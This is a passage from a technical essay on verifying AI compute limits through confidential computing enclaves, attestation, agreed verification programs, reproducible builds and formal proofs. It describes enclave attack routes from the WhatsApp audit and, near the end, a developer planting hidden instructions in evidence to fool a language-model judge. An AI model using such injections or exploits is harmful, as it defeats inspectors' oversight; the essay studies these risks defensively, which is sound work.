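How much the protection slows computation at this scale is less clear. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises "near-unencrypted performance" for the rack, but this is the seller's own claim. Schnabl and colleagues guessed in 2025 that a finished version of their system on confidential GPUs might reduce its overhead to about five times. The two estimates refer to different systems, and a replay would need its own measurements, because chips exchange data constantly during training and each exchange must be encrypted.

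### Same hash, different behaviour

*Measurement completeness* means that the measurement covers everything that can affect the program's behaviour. If the agreed program reads a settings file when it starts, and the measurement doesn't include that file, whoever controls the file can change what the program does while the inspector still sees the right hash. Gloria Z thinks such gaps are perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, because an attacker who finds one doesn't have to break the chip or the hash function. Sandia found a gap of this kind in TRIS.

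The WhatsApp audit is a good test of how easily such gaps arise, because Meta wanted the system to withstand its own engineers and gave the auditors its source code and access to the machines. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025. They found 28 issues and rated eight high severity.

One of the eight involved a disk image that the host supplies when the virtual machine starts. The disk held a file of environment variables, which are settings that Linux passes to a program as it starts. The variable LD_PRELOAD makes Linux load extra code into the program. A Meta engineer with access to the host could have set this variable and put malicious code on the same disk, disguised as a harmless data file. The code would have run with full privileges and could have copied out users' messages. The launch digest would have stayed the same because it didn't cover the disk.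 Meta now restricts the characters that these settings may contain and rejects dangerous variables.

Another gap involved ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system and can contain small programs that run during startup. The hypervisor could add its own tables without changing the launch digest. Hess and colleagues tested this by inventing a device whose startup routine wrote a recognisable number to a chosen memory address, and they then found the number there inside the protected machine. An attacker could have used the same method to read messages or keys. Meta replaced the bootloader with one that checks the tables.

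The auditors rated a third mistake as low severity, but it would be serious in a compute check. To hash a folder of private files, such as model weights, Meta hashed each file's contents and then hashed those hashes in alphabetical order of the file names, but it didn't hash the names themselves. Suppose a developer uses this method to commit to three files of training records, log_1, log_2 and log_3, and the verification program counts the operations in every file whose name starts with "log". The developer can later rename log_3 to notes. The order stays the same, so the hash still matches the commitment, but the program skips the records in that file. Hashing the names and folder structure along with the contents would prevent this. It is unclear whether Meta made this change, because the audit's summary lists the issue as resolved but its detailed entry lists it as unresolved.

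Even correctly hashed data can be dangerous if the program treats it as code. WhatsApp's servers loaded model weights from pickle files, a common Python format that can contain executable code, though Meta has since fixed this. In a joint check the developer supplies the weights, so a malicious file could take over the verification program and make it return a pass. Schnabl and colleagues guard against this by running the model and the test code in a sandbox, a closed-off area inside the enclave from which they can't interfere with the measurements.

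Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues before launch, partly resolved four, and gave reasons for leaving the other eight, all of low or informational severity, unresolved. Trail of Bits concludes that these were flaws in implementation rather than in the idea of enclaves, and that other systems will probably repeat them. It recommends including every input in the measurement or treating it as hostile, and testing what happens when a component misbehaves. This seems right, but it is only mildly reassuring for a treaty. Meta and its auditors wanted to find and close gaps, but a rival that finds one in a joint program has a strong reason to keep it secret.

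### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that software with a certain hash started in an enclave, with certain security settings, on a chip that holds a certain key. The nonce also proves that the chip signed the report after the inspector asked for it.

All of this assumes that nobody has extracted the key from the chip. Hess and colleagues write that keys from compromised AMD processors are freely available online and that AMD still issues certificates for those chips. WhatsApp originally accepted a report from any AMD chip, so an attacker could have used one of these keys. Meta now publishes a list of its authorised machines in an outside log. The two sides in a joint check could go further and accept reports only from the chips they installed together. This wouldn't settle whether they can trust the manufacturer or keep physical attackers out.

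The attestation report describes the software only as it started. An attacker who exploits a kernel bug an hour later can replace programs or change settings without changing the launch digest. The report also doesn't show that the software is correct, so the enclave will run code with any mistakes that both sides missed in their audit. Both sides need to confirm that the file they hashed was built from the source code they read, which reproducible builds let them do. Even a correct program will give a wrong verdict if the developer gives it invented logs.

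Finally, the attestation report doesn't show what else is running. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor can start a second virtual machine next to the attested one, with a different model and no monitoring. This matters if the two sides want to use attestation to account for a developer's whole data centre. In Gloria Z's example, a developer hides 1% of the capacity of a centre with 10,000 GPUs that each do 10^15 operations per second. The hidden capacity would take about 100 days to reach 10^24 operations, a threshold that MIRI has proposed for a treaty, and about 32 years to reach a cap of 10^26. A loophole of this size is therefore much more dangerous under a strict cap.

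A second program on the neutral machine can't read the evidence because it doesn't have the key. But if the host colludes with the developer, they could run the agreed program repeatedly until its random sample misses the forbidden stretch of training, then send the inspector only that verdict. The program can prevent this by deriving its sample from the inspector's nonce, so that every run with that nonce checks the same stretches.

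## How do the two sides agree on the program?

An attestation is useful only if the two sides have already agreed on a program. They have to turn the wording of a treaty or licence into code that gives an answer for every possible input. A person knows roughly what a cap of 10^26 operations means, but the code must specify which operations count, where the training of one model ends and the next begins, and what to do when a file is missing.

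### From a rule to a test

The sides first narrow the rule to a specific claim, such as one about a named training run between two dates. They then turn the claim into a test by deciding what evidence the program reads, how it computes a result, what threshold it compares the result with, how much error it allows for, and which answers it may release.

Some rules are easier to write as a program than others. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching a secure processor to every AI chip to enforce agreed rules, and lists rules the processor could enforce. Caps on operations or dataset size are already numbers. A ban on certain types of training data is harder, because the program has to recognise the banned type, and even experts would disagree about some documents.

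Rules about what a model can do are harder still. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that facts about training are poor evidence of a model's capabilities or safety, and that testing its behaviour is more useful. But testing requires turning a rule such as "the model must not help people build biological weapons" into "the model scores below Y on these questions", and the two sides have to negotiate both Y and the questions.

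The early steps of the program are similar for all these rules. Baker and colleagues observe that much of the problem is identifying which models, data and code the developer used, so that the desired tests can run on them.

### The compute cap as a program

A minimal program for the 10^26 cap could look like this:

```
allowed outputs: PASS, FAIL, UNDECIDED, ERROR
cap = 10^26,  margin = 10%

for each log and checkpoint on the list of commitments:
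    if the file is missing:                        release UNDECIDED, stop
    if hash(random number ‖ file) ≠ commitment:    release ERROR, stop

total = 0
for each training run that counts:
    N = number of parameters, read from the checkpoints
    D = number of tokens processed, added up from the logs
    total = total + 6 × N × D

if total × (1 + margin) < cap:    release PASS
otherwise:                        release FAIL
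```

Checkpoints are saved copies of the weights. The factor 6 is a standard approximation of the number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6.

Take a hypothetical model with 4 × 10^11 parameters and 3 × 10^13 tokens of training. Then

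6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25.

With the 10% margin this becomes 7.92 × 10^25, which is below 10^26, so the program releases "pass".

The program takes N from the checkpoints because a developer could understate it. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these models N should include only the parameters used per token. If the 4 × 10^11 parameters were the fifth of a larger model's parameters used for each token, a program that counted all of them would get 3.6 × 10^26 and wrongly fail the developer. D is the number of tokens processed, so a document processed twice counts twice.

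### What the sides would argue about

Most of the argument would be about the phrase "each training run that counts". Suppose the same hypothetical developer did some other things too:

- After the main run it used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and learns from the ones that score well. The model wrote 5 × 10^12 tokens, at 2 operations per parameter, and then trained on them, at 6. This adds 1.6 × 10^25 operations.
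- It had abandoned an earlier attempt halfway through, after 3.6 × 10^25 operations.
- To save memory, its software discarded intermediate results during the main run and computed them again later. If the software does this throughout the model, the chips do about 8 operations per parameter and token instead of 6.

The verdict depends on which of these the program includes. In units of 10^25 operations, so that the cap is 10:

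| What the program counts | Operations | With 10% margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 7.2 | 7.9 | pass |
| Main run, including repeated operations | 9.6 | 10.6 | fail |
| Main run and reinforcement learning | 8.8 | 9.7 | pass |
| Main run, reinforcement learning and abandoned attempt | 12.4 | 13.6 | fail |

The developer can reasonably argue that the abandoned attempt contributed nothing to the model, and that repeated operations don't make it more capable. The inspector might answer that the developer learned from the abandoned attempt how to do the successful one. The treaty's wording doesn't settle this, so whoever writes the program partly decides what the treaty means.

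A program that checks each run separately also has an obvious loophole. A developer could train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, declare it finished, and then "fine-tune" it with another 6 × 10^25. Both runs would pass. To close the loophole, a run that starts from existing weights can inherit their total:

total(new run) = 6 × N × D + total(run that produced the starting weights).

This is easy to program if the developer has committed to every checkpoint. It doesn't work for a developer who starts from another company's published weights, because the logs behind those weights may be unavailable. The sides would need to agree on an estimate for such cases.

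The margin is needed because logs contain errors and the formula leaves out some operations, such as those that relate the tokens of a long text to one another. The main-run example passes with any margin up to about 38%. But a 10% margin effectively lowers the cap to 9.1 × 10^25, so a developer who used 9.5 × 10^25 would fail despite having kept the rule. The program could instead apply the margin in both directions, passing totals below 9.1 × 10^25, failing totals above 11.1 × 10^25, and releasing "undecided" for anything in between. This is fairer to the developer but leaves the inspector with more undecided cases.

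Missing logs may be the hardest point to agree on. If a missing file leads to "undecided" without consequences, a developer who expects to fail will claim to have lost one. Submitting a wrong file to get "error" would work just as well. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation of procedure, and that inspectors can presume it hides a real violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption seems too harsh when a file is missing because a disk failed.

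A gentler rule would count any gap in the logs as if the chips had run at top speed throughout. Suppose the main run used 30,000 H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. Each missing day would then add 2.6 × 10^24 operations to the total, and the developer could lose the logs for eight days and still pass. But Petrie and colleagues put the H100's speed at almost twice that for 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise. If the program uses this speed, the developer can lose only four days of logs. A treaty that refers only to "operations" doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of arithmetic.

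### Signing a plan

The sides could record all these decisions in a *plan*, which lists the inputs, the steps of the computation and the outputs. Both sides sign every step and the order in which the steps feed into each other, and the enclave runs nothing else. In the compute example, the inputs are the commitments, logs and checkpoints, and the output is one of four words. If the enclave loads the plan after starting up, the launch measurement doesn't cover it, so the signed report that comes with the verdict should include the plan's hash.

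The two sides negotiate a plan much as they would a contract, with one side writing a draft and the two trading edits. This can take longer than the computation itself. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes tests of a Google model inside an enclave and identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

A step in a plan can be ordinary code, which both sides sign word for word, or an instruction to a specific AI model whose weights are public. The instructions are meant for rules that ordinary code can't express, such as the ban on certain types of data. In a working demonstration, a user uploads her chat messages, and an AI company may learn only how many of the conversations are about work and how many are personal. A model first checks that the company's question falls within the agreed policy, then sorts the conversations. Ordinary code screens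 the result for personal information and withholds counts for very small groups.

A program is harder to agree on when it includes an AI model, because two instructions that look equivalent may give different answers on documents the inspector has never seen. Since the model is public, each side can try the instruction on its own examples before signing. But the developer can also use its copy to search for wording that fools the model. To make this harder, the plan can name several models and let the enclave choose one at random when the check starts. The last step should still be ordinary code that can release only the agreed answers, whatever the model writes.

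The developer doesn't have to be a signatory. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and data, and the developer only supplies its encrypted weights. The enclave publishes one aggregated result in a public log, where users can check that a model passed a regulator-approved version of the test. This could work within one country, because the developer has to accept the regulator's authority anyway. Between rival states, the developer would have to let code it has never seen process its weights.

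### Secret tests and open code

The compute cap doesn't need a secret test, because the program picks the stretches it replays at random. But when the program tests a model's behaviour, the questions need to stay secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that a developer who sees them could train the model to do badly on a test of dangerous skills, or to behave safely only on the test. The developer, in turn, wants to know what the inspector's code will do with the model's weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a "mutual privacy problem", meaning that each side needs information the other wants to keep private.

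The simplest solution is to separate the code from the questions. Both sides read and sign the code that loads the model, asks the questions and scores the answers. The inspector sends the questions into the enclave as encrypted data, just as the developer sends the weights. The developer therefore learns how the inspector scores answers, but can't object to questions that are unfair or try to draw out trade secrets. Being unable to object matters more if the inspector can read the model's answers. A hash of the question set at least lets the developer confirm that the inspector used the same questions for everyone.

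The inspector still has to write code for data they can't see. The data's owner can help by providing mock data, which has the same format as the real data but invented contents. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes how the video platform Dailymotion did this for outside researchers studying its recommendation algorithm. The researchers could develop their code on the mock data before running it on the real data. EleutherAI describes a similar procedure for private training data. Working from mock data gives the inspector less room to explore, because they will miss questions that would only occur to someone looking at the real data.

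The code may also contain secrets. A developer's code for running its model partly reveals how the model is built, and an inspector's scoring code can reveal what the inspector is looking for. Trask and colleagues suggest that each side black out the sensitive parts. The enclave then guarantees that the hidden code calls only functions from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and that none of these functions can send data out. They argue that even a secret model consists of elementary operations that aren't secret.

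This approach protects confidentiality better than it protects the correctness of the verdict. Hidden code that uses only permitted arithmetic could still recognise questions that look like a test and make the model answer them more cautiously. The approved list was also difficult to apply. Google's code relied on proprietary functions that were too much work to replace for the pilot, so part of the code was neither inspected nor checked against the list. AVERI, the non-profit that ran one of the evaluations, knowingly accepted this, but an inspector from a rival state probably wouldn't.

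### Versions, signatures and expiry dates

The agreed program won't stay the same for long, because somebody will find a bug, the enclave's operating system will need a security patch, or the rule itself will change. Each change gives the program a new hash. *MAGE* (2020), which describes how a group of enclaves can attest to each other, deliberately leaves out updates. It argues that a new version may behave differently, so people should inspect it again before they trust it.

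Requiring two signatures is simple for a single check. Both sides sign a short record containing the program's hash, version number and expiry date, and each rejects an attestation that doesn't match it. *AGAPECert* (2022) uses the same arrangement, with a regulator and a data owner both approving the enclave's code in advance.

Correcting the program is harder if the enclave collects evidence for months and stores it under a key that only the agreed program can use, because a corrected version would have a different hash and couldn't read the old evidence. *It Takes Two to #MeToo* (2018) proposes writing an exception into the first version, so that the enclave gives its key to a different program if enough people approve, including some whose approval isn't normally needed. The paper notes that this undermines the system's purpose, which is to keep the key out of human hands. In *Trust Management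 as a Service* (2020), a policy board has to approve each new version before it can start, and the system automatically stops accepting a version if the supplier withdraws it as unsafe.

*Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (2022) has every enclave keep a permanent log of the hashes of all the code it has run, so that a dishonest programmer can't erase the evidence of a malicious update. Such a log would be useful in a joint check, but it can't replace advance approval, because the weights may be stolen before anyone reads it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) adds that protecting a log from tampering isn't enough unless the system around it also makes sure every relevant event gets recorded.

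Petrie and colleagues describe the most complete procedure for changing agreed rules. A chip accepts an update only if k of n authorised parties have signed it, and each update can also change who those parties are and how many must sign. The chip needs a new licence at regular intervals, for example every three months, and stops working without a valid one. Each licence sets the lowest version number still allowed. Shorter licences bring updates into force faster but make more work for the operators.

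Forced updates are less important for a neutral enclave, because the signed report shows which version produced the verdict and the inspector can reject an old one. But both parties must sign any change, so either can block it, and expiry dates affect who benefits from the deadlock. If the program has no expiry date, a developer who has found a bug that lets forbidden runs pass can refuse the correction and keep the faulty version in force. If the program expires and the developer needs a pass to continue training, the inspector can stall the training by refusing to sign a new version.

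Petrie and colleagues' partial answer is to let devices return at any time to a permanently approved version with a minimal set of rules. In the compute example, this could be a cruder program that counts every declared chip-hour as if the chip had run at full speed. Neither side would like it much, so both would have a reason to agree on something better.

### How a consortium votes on code

Microsoft's *Confidential Consortium Framework* (CCF) is open-source software that handles this kind of joint control. It runs a shared service on a network of enclaves for organisations that don't have to trust each other or the operator. The members write their voting rules as a program called the constitution. According to Microsoft's *Governance*, the constitution contains the actions that members may propose and the functions that check a proposal, count the votes and carry out the decision.

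Votes are also small programs. A vote can be a plain yes or no, or it can set a condition, such as approving a certificate only if it is valid for at most 365 days. Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal* gives an example with three members, one of whom proposes to admit a fourth. The first member votes yes, the second votes no, and the proposal passes as soon as the third votes yes. Members sign their votes, and CCF records them unencrypted in a ledger, so anyone who audits the ledger can see who approved what.

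To change the code, the members first register the measurement of the new version. Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations* explains that nodes running the new code can join only after the members approve it, and that the old and new versions run side by side for a while. In a joint check, two versions could be valid at the same time, so every verdict would have to be labeled with the version that produced it.

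A simple majority is a poor rule for rivals. With only two members, it gives each a veto, but if they admit the host as a neutral third member, the inspector and the host could together replace the program against the developer's will. One of CCF's sample constitutions gives each member a veto. The members can amend the constitution under its own rules, so the veto would have to cover amendments as well.

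Urgent security patches are difficult under any of these constitutions. If the operator of the machines isn't a member, it can't install a patch until the members have voted, which leaves the flaw open. If the constitution lets the operator update the code by itself, it can patch at once, but Microsoft acknowledges that it could also slip in changes that get around the constitution's other limits.

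For a joint check, the two sides could let either one suspend a version it believes to be unsafe, but require both to approve a replacement. The evidence would then be safe while they argue about the patch. However, an inspector could suspend the program just to delay a competitor's training run, so the agreement might let a suspension expire after two weeks unless the inspector has shown the developer the flaw.

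## How can each side check that the program does only what was agreed?

Before signing any version of the program, the developer wants to rule out hidden code that leaks information about its model, and the inspector wants to rule out hidden code that produces a false pass. Even an extra space after the word "fail" could leak information if the program adds it only when the model has more than 100 layers. A single condition could also produce a false pass, such as one that counts any log containing a certain 20-digit number as zero operations. Either flaw could be a mistake, or the side that drafted the code could have put it there on purpose.

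### From the source code to the attested hash

People audit source code, but the enclave's measurement covers the software that a compiler and other tools produce from it. To connect the two, each side builds the software on its own machines from the source it has read and computes its hash. If both sides get the same hash and the attestation later contains it, the enclave has loaded the software built from the audited source.

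This works only if the build is *reproducible*, meaning that the same source always produces a bit-for-bit identical file. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible, and Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) list the usual causes in *They don't care about this*. For instance, build tools write the time or a folder's name into the file, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. These differences are harmless, but they change the file's hash just as hidden code that leaks data would.

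The two sides also need to build from the same inputs. A program usually relies on many libraries that the build tools download, and if the build instructions specify the latest version, two builds a week apart may differ. The sides therefore *pin* every library, compiler and build script by recording its hash, and the build stops if a download doesn't match. According to *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026), the usual way of building images for Amazon's Nitro enclaves is generally not reproducible, but building them with Nix, which pins dependencies in this way, is reproducible. *Kettle* (2026) describes a system for building software inside enclaves. The system has a stricter mode that packs all the inputs into the measured image, so the build needs nothing from the network, though the image is larger.

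Wilde and colleagues checked how many real enclave projects an outsider could rebuild. Of 115 deployments, only 27 offered both the source code and a reference to compare the result with. The researchers compiled 25 of those, but only ten gave enough information to reproduce the measurement, and three of the ten did so only after the developers supplied unpublished details. Ten of the 12 developers they interviewed said they didn't prioritise or even consider reproducibility. Two sides in a joint check start from a better position, because they both have the source and can agree on the build tools before anyone writes the program. But they would have to insist on reproducibility from the beginning, since every supplier's component can change the measurement.

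Matching hashes don't rule out a malicious compiler, and the warhead-inspection device CIVET had the same weakness. A partial remedy is *diverse double-compiling*, in which the two sides compile the compiler's own source code with two unrelated compilers, ideally with each side trusting one of them. The two resulting versions of the compiler will differ as files but should behave identically. Each version then compiles the same source again. If the build is reproducible and the two results differ, one of the original compilers has probably added something.

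### A small image with separate parts

The two sides can shorten the audit by using a minimal image of the kind Gloria Z describes, which contains only a kernel, the program that starts the system, and the application. It has no shell for typing commands, no remote login and no software installer, so an intruder who gets in through a bug has few tools to use.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an AI auditor whose 86.3-megabyte image has no shell or installer. The image is small by current standards, but it's over 20,000 times the size of the warhead-inspection program that Kütt and Glaser wrote for the Apple IIe, and it doesn't include the kernel or the language model.

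The program has to open files that a possibly dishonest party prepared, so it is safer to put the code that reads logs or runs the model in a sandbox, like the one Schnabl and colleagues use. A small control program outside the sandbox would check the hashes, apply the agreed test and release the verdict. The steel plate between the two computers in Sandia's TRIS had a similar purpose.

This separation protects the developer better than the inspector. Suppose a malformed log lets someone take over the code that reads logs. The hijacked code can't send anything out, so the weights stay inside the enclave. But it can report 7 × 10^25 operations when the log contains 2 × 10^26, and the control program will then return a pass because it is working correctly from a false number. The inspector therefore needs the reading code to be simple as well. For example, it could accept only fixed-length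 records of numbers and stop at anything else.

### What a proof can establish

In *formal verification*, people prove mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input, and a computer checks each step of the proof. The developer cares most about a property called *non-interference*. In its strict form, nothing that an observer sees depends on the secret. A verdict has to depend on the secret a little, so the two sides need a weaker form. Let s be the evidence, T(s) the answer that the agreed test should give, and P(s) everything the inspector sees when the program runs. The requirement is that

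if T(s₁) = T(s₂), then P(s₁) = P(s₂), for all s₁ and s₂.

Here is a small program that breaks this rule:

```
if total × 1.1 < cap:          release PASS
otherwise, if layers is even:  release FAIL
otherwise:                     release UNDECIDED
```

Suppose two training runs each use 1.2 × 10^26 operations and have complete logs, but one trains a model with 80 layers and the other a model with 81. The agreed test gives "fail" for both, but the program releases "fail" for the first and "undecided" for the second. The inspector can therefore learn whether the number of layers is even. A filter that allows only the four agreed words wouldn't catch this, because both words are among them.

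The inspector needs a proof that P(s) = T(s) for every s, because non-interference alone would allow a program that always releases "pass". This equality also implies non-interference, so one proof could serve both sides. But the proof covers only what P includes. If P represents the released word but not the time it takes to appear, the program can satisfy the theorem and still leak information through its timing.

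The best-known verified system software is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009, a team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed a proof that its C code behaves as specified. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took roughly 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools. The team later proved a form of non-interference, meaning that programs in separate partitions can't exchange information except through permitted channels. That proof doesn't rule out leaks through timing, and it assumes that the hardware works correctly.

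At this pace, about 435 lines per person-year, verifying a million lines would take some 2,300 person-years. Linux has around 40 million lines, although a minimal image omits most of them. Replaying part of a training run also requires a GPU driver, a machine-learning framework and fast-arithmetic libraries, and Nvidia doesn't publish the source of many of its libraries. Even with unlimited labour, a proof needs an exact specification, and nobody knows how to write one for "this model classifies documents correctly". According to the Lawfare article, people can inspect code down to the byte and prove it correct for its purpose. That is realistic for a program that adds up operations from a log, but not yet for the software that replays the training.

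*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes formally verifying only the small devices that supervise its untrusted AI chips. To replay a sampled computation, such a device gives the chips the inputs but not the result the developer claimed, then compares their result with the claimed one. Rigged chips therefore can't simply return the claimed result, although a developer might try to hide it in the inputs. As evidence that a checker can be small enough to formally verify, the overview cites TrustGuard, a prototype whose checking circuit takes 3,543 lines of hardware code. It also calls for at least three independently built systems that must agree before any output is released, so a hidden way to force a pass would have to exist in all of them.

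### Test cases with planted violations

The two sides can also run the finished software on invented evidence for which they know the right answer. For the example program with a cap of 10^26 and a 10% margin, the test set might include these cases:

| Invented evidence | Right answer |
|---|---|
| One run of 9.0 × 10^25 operations | pass |
| One run of 9.2 × 10^25 operations | fail |
| Two runs of 6 × 10^25, the second starting from the first one's weights | fail |
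| A log in which someone changed one number after the commitment | error |
| A missing log | undecided |

To look for leaks, testers can change a secret, such as the number of layers, without changing the correct verdict, then check whether the program's verdict, its format or the time it takes to appear changes. They can also use *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds the program huge numbers of random or damaged inputs to provoke a failure. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that a clean fuzzing result shows only that no failure occurred during that round of testing. A checked proof, in contrast, establishes a theorem under its stated assumptions.

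Tests are much better at finding mistakes than sabotage. Suppose the program contains a hidden rule that returns a pass whenever one particular 64-bit number appears in the log. Purely random tests at a billion per second would need up to 585 years to try every value, while someone reading the code is far more likely to notice the rule. A program that can read a clock or the machine's serial number could also answer correctly during the tests and wrongly later, like a warhead detector with a hidden switch.

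### Code that one side won't show

The inspector can't read all the code if the developer blacks out the parts that reveal how its model works. Imamura proposes running the audit tools inside an enclave instead. One enclave builds the program and signs a statement linking the hash of the source code to the measurement of the built program. Another runs the agreed tools on the source and signs a statement linking the hash of the source to their findings. The inspector checks that both statements refer to the same source and build settings, and that the measurement matches the one in the running program's attestation. Imamura's prototype runs Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for insecure patterns.

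The developer could run many audits and present only the favourable ones, so the inspector has to prescribe the tools and their settings in advance. Even then, the tools can miss serious problems. Bandit might flag a dangerous way of loading a file, but it would not flag a line that sets the operation count to zero, because that is ordinary Python. A clean audit therefore gives a rival state little reason to accept code it has never read.

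### AI tools that look for bugs

Imamura's list of tools includes AI models that audit code. Unlike a scanner, a language model can compare a program with a description of what it should do. When Rowstron tried the AI auditor on its own code, the auditor found that the program lacked the limit on the number of questions described in the draft paper. The two sides need to find such gaps between agreement and code. But one success doesn't show how often such a tool would miss something.

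Attackers can use the same bug-finding tools, and either side of a joint check may be an attacker as well as a reviewer. The inspector has a strong incentive to report a hidden flaw that lets the developer pass wrongly, but also some incentive to keep quiet about one that leaks the developer's information. The developer's incentives are the opposite. If their tools are about equally good, each side should find and report most of the flaws that would hurt it. If one side has a much better model, it may find a flaw that the other misses and keep it secret to exploit later. This is a particular concern for inspectors, because the developers they check build the best models. An inspector could reasonably ask for access to the developer's strongest bug-finding model before signing.

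AI could help the reviewer by writing formal proofs. A proof checker gives the same result whether a person or an untrusted model wrote the proof, so neither side would have to trust the model. If proofs took much less work with AI than they did for the seL4 microkernel, the sides could verify larger programs. People on both sides would still have to agree on what to prove.

### Can anyone audit a language model that acts as judge?

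A plan can let a language model make some judgements, such as whether a document belongs to a banned type of training data. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) treats such a model as a trusted third party, which must keep no memory of earlier cases.

The developer's fear of leaks is fairly easy to address, because ordinary code that runs after the model can limit the output to one bit per run, as in *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader argument that guardrails inside AI models will prove inadequate and that the surrounding system has to provide the security.

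The inspector's fear of a false pass is harder to address. Shumailov and colleagues concede that their guarantees are heuristic, partly because instructions in ordinary language don't always define a function precisely enough to prove that the model computes it. The model's answers can also vary. In Rowstron's tests, 18 answers to the more subjective questions changed between two rounds of audits. The sides can fix the model's settings and the order of its arithmetic so that the same evidence always gives the same answer, but a slight rewording of a document might still change the verdict.

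A dishonest developer can also hide instructions to the judge in the evidence, such as a code comment telling it to ignore violations, and test them beforehand on its own copy of a public model. Rowstron accepts that nobody can keep such text away from a judge that has to read the files. *Agentic Witnessing* instead requires the developer to commit to all the files beforehand, and has both the developer and the enclave sign a record of everything the judge read, so a developer who cheats leaves signed evidence of it. That may deter a company that could end up in court, but it is less useful between states, because the detailed record is encrypted and only the developer can open it.

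Keeping the judge's weights secret would make it harder for the developer to practice fooling it, but at least one side would have to trust a model it can't examine. A reader commenting on *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* suggests a panel of five models from five companies in different countries. Ordinary code would release only the majority's answer, so the developer would have to fool at least three models. This helps if the models have different weaknesses, but hidden instructions that fool one model may well fool others.

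The sides can at least measure how often a judge misses violations by planting some. Rowstron did something similar by giving the system the wrong paper for each codebase, and the system rejected every mismatch. If a judge catches all n planted violations, its true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so catching all of 300 would support a rate below 1%. But this holds only for violations that resemble the planted ones, and a developer who wants to cheat will look for other kinds.

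The two sides can audit everything around a language-model judge, but they can only test the judge itself. It seems reasonable to let the judge select evidence for closer checks, but much riskier to let it clear a developer without any other check. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes rules under which AI systems may gather evidence in an audit, but a named human must issue the opinion. This is difficult in a neutral enclave, because a human who takes responsibility for the opinion will want to see the evidence. The rules also give the lowest grade for independence to a model that judges the work of its own model family, which the two sides can avoid by choosing a judge that the developer didn't build.

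## How does the program know the weights and logs are the real ones?

The program can't distinguish a true log from a well-made false one by reading it. If a developer trains with 2 × 10^26 operations and submits consistent records of a run less than half that size, the program will release "pass" even if it and the enclave both work perfectly. The inspector needs to know whether the records have changed since the developer made them, whether they describe the run that produced the model, and whether any are missing. Hashes almost completely solve the problem of later changes, but it is much harder to establish where the records came from and whether they are complete.

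### Committing while the training runs

A training run produces many thousands of records: checkpoints, batches of data and log entries. A *hash tree*, also known as a Merkle tree, lets the developer commit to all of them with a single hash. With four records, the developer hashes each one together with its own random number to get h₁ to h₄, and then hashes the results in pairs:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂),  h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄),  root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄).

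The inspector stores only the root. If the program later checks record 3, the developer supplies that record, its random number, h₄ and h₁₂. The program computes h₃, then h₃₄, then the root, and compares the result with the inspector's copy. The developer doesn't have to share the other records, and their hashes reveal nothing useful about them. Even with a million records, the program needs only 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes. This helps with checking the compute cap, because the program can read all the token counts but needs only a few of the checkpoints, which may be terabytes each.

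A developer who commits only after the run has ended can invent a training history to fit the final weights. In the simplest example, from *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), the developer claims that training started from the final weights, which would make it appear that the model took almost no training. The two sides can block this by requiring starting weights that come from an agreed random seed, but the developer could still delete a month from the middle of the log.

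*SciCheck* (2026) therefore has the trainer commit during the run. After each pass through the data, the trainer hashes the latest checkpoints into a tree and records the root on a shared ledger. A random number generated afterward, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, determines which stretches of training a verifier will repeat. The trainer keeps those stretches and deletes the rest, which saves a lot of storage, but treaty inspectors can't return to a deleted stretch if they become suspicious later. A developer that goes through most of its data only once would also have to commit more often, perhaps every hour.

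A checkpoint must contain everything the program needs to continue the training, which is more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also saves the running averages that influence how far each weight moves, the state of the random-number generator, and the positions in the data and the training schedule. Recording every step in full would take too long, so *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes separate compact fingerprints for the weights, the data and the rest of the training state. A dishonest developer can still commit to invented numbers from the start.

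### Recording outside the developer's control

Invented records are harder to pass off if the inspector's equipment does the recording. Baker and colleagues sketch a scheme in which taps on the network log random samples of everything that goes into or out of the AI chips, including the code they run. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* develops the idea into a full procedure:

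1. The two sides put a group of AI servers inside a guarded perimeter. Tapped cables are the only links to the outside.
2. The taps hash all the traffic, one group of packets at a time. They use fixed circuits instead of software and don't interpret the contents.
3. The hashes go to the inspector along an optical fibre. A splitter gives the developer an identical copy, so the developer can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving.
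4. Each side notes when the hashes arrive. The taps send no timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message.
5. The developer keeps the traffic itself on site and writes a list of which hashes belong to which job.
6. At any later time, the inspector picks hashes at random and sends them through a one-way link to a protected room in the data centre.
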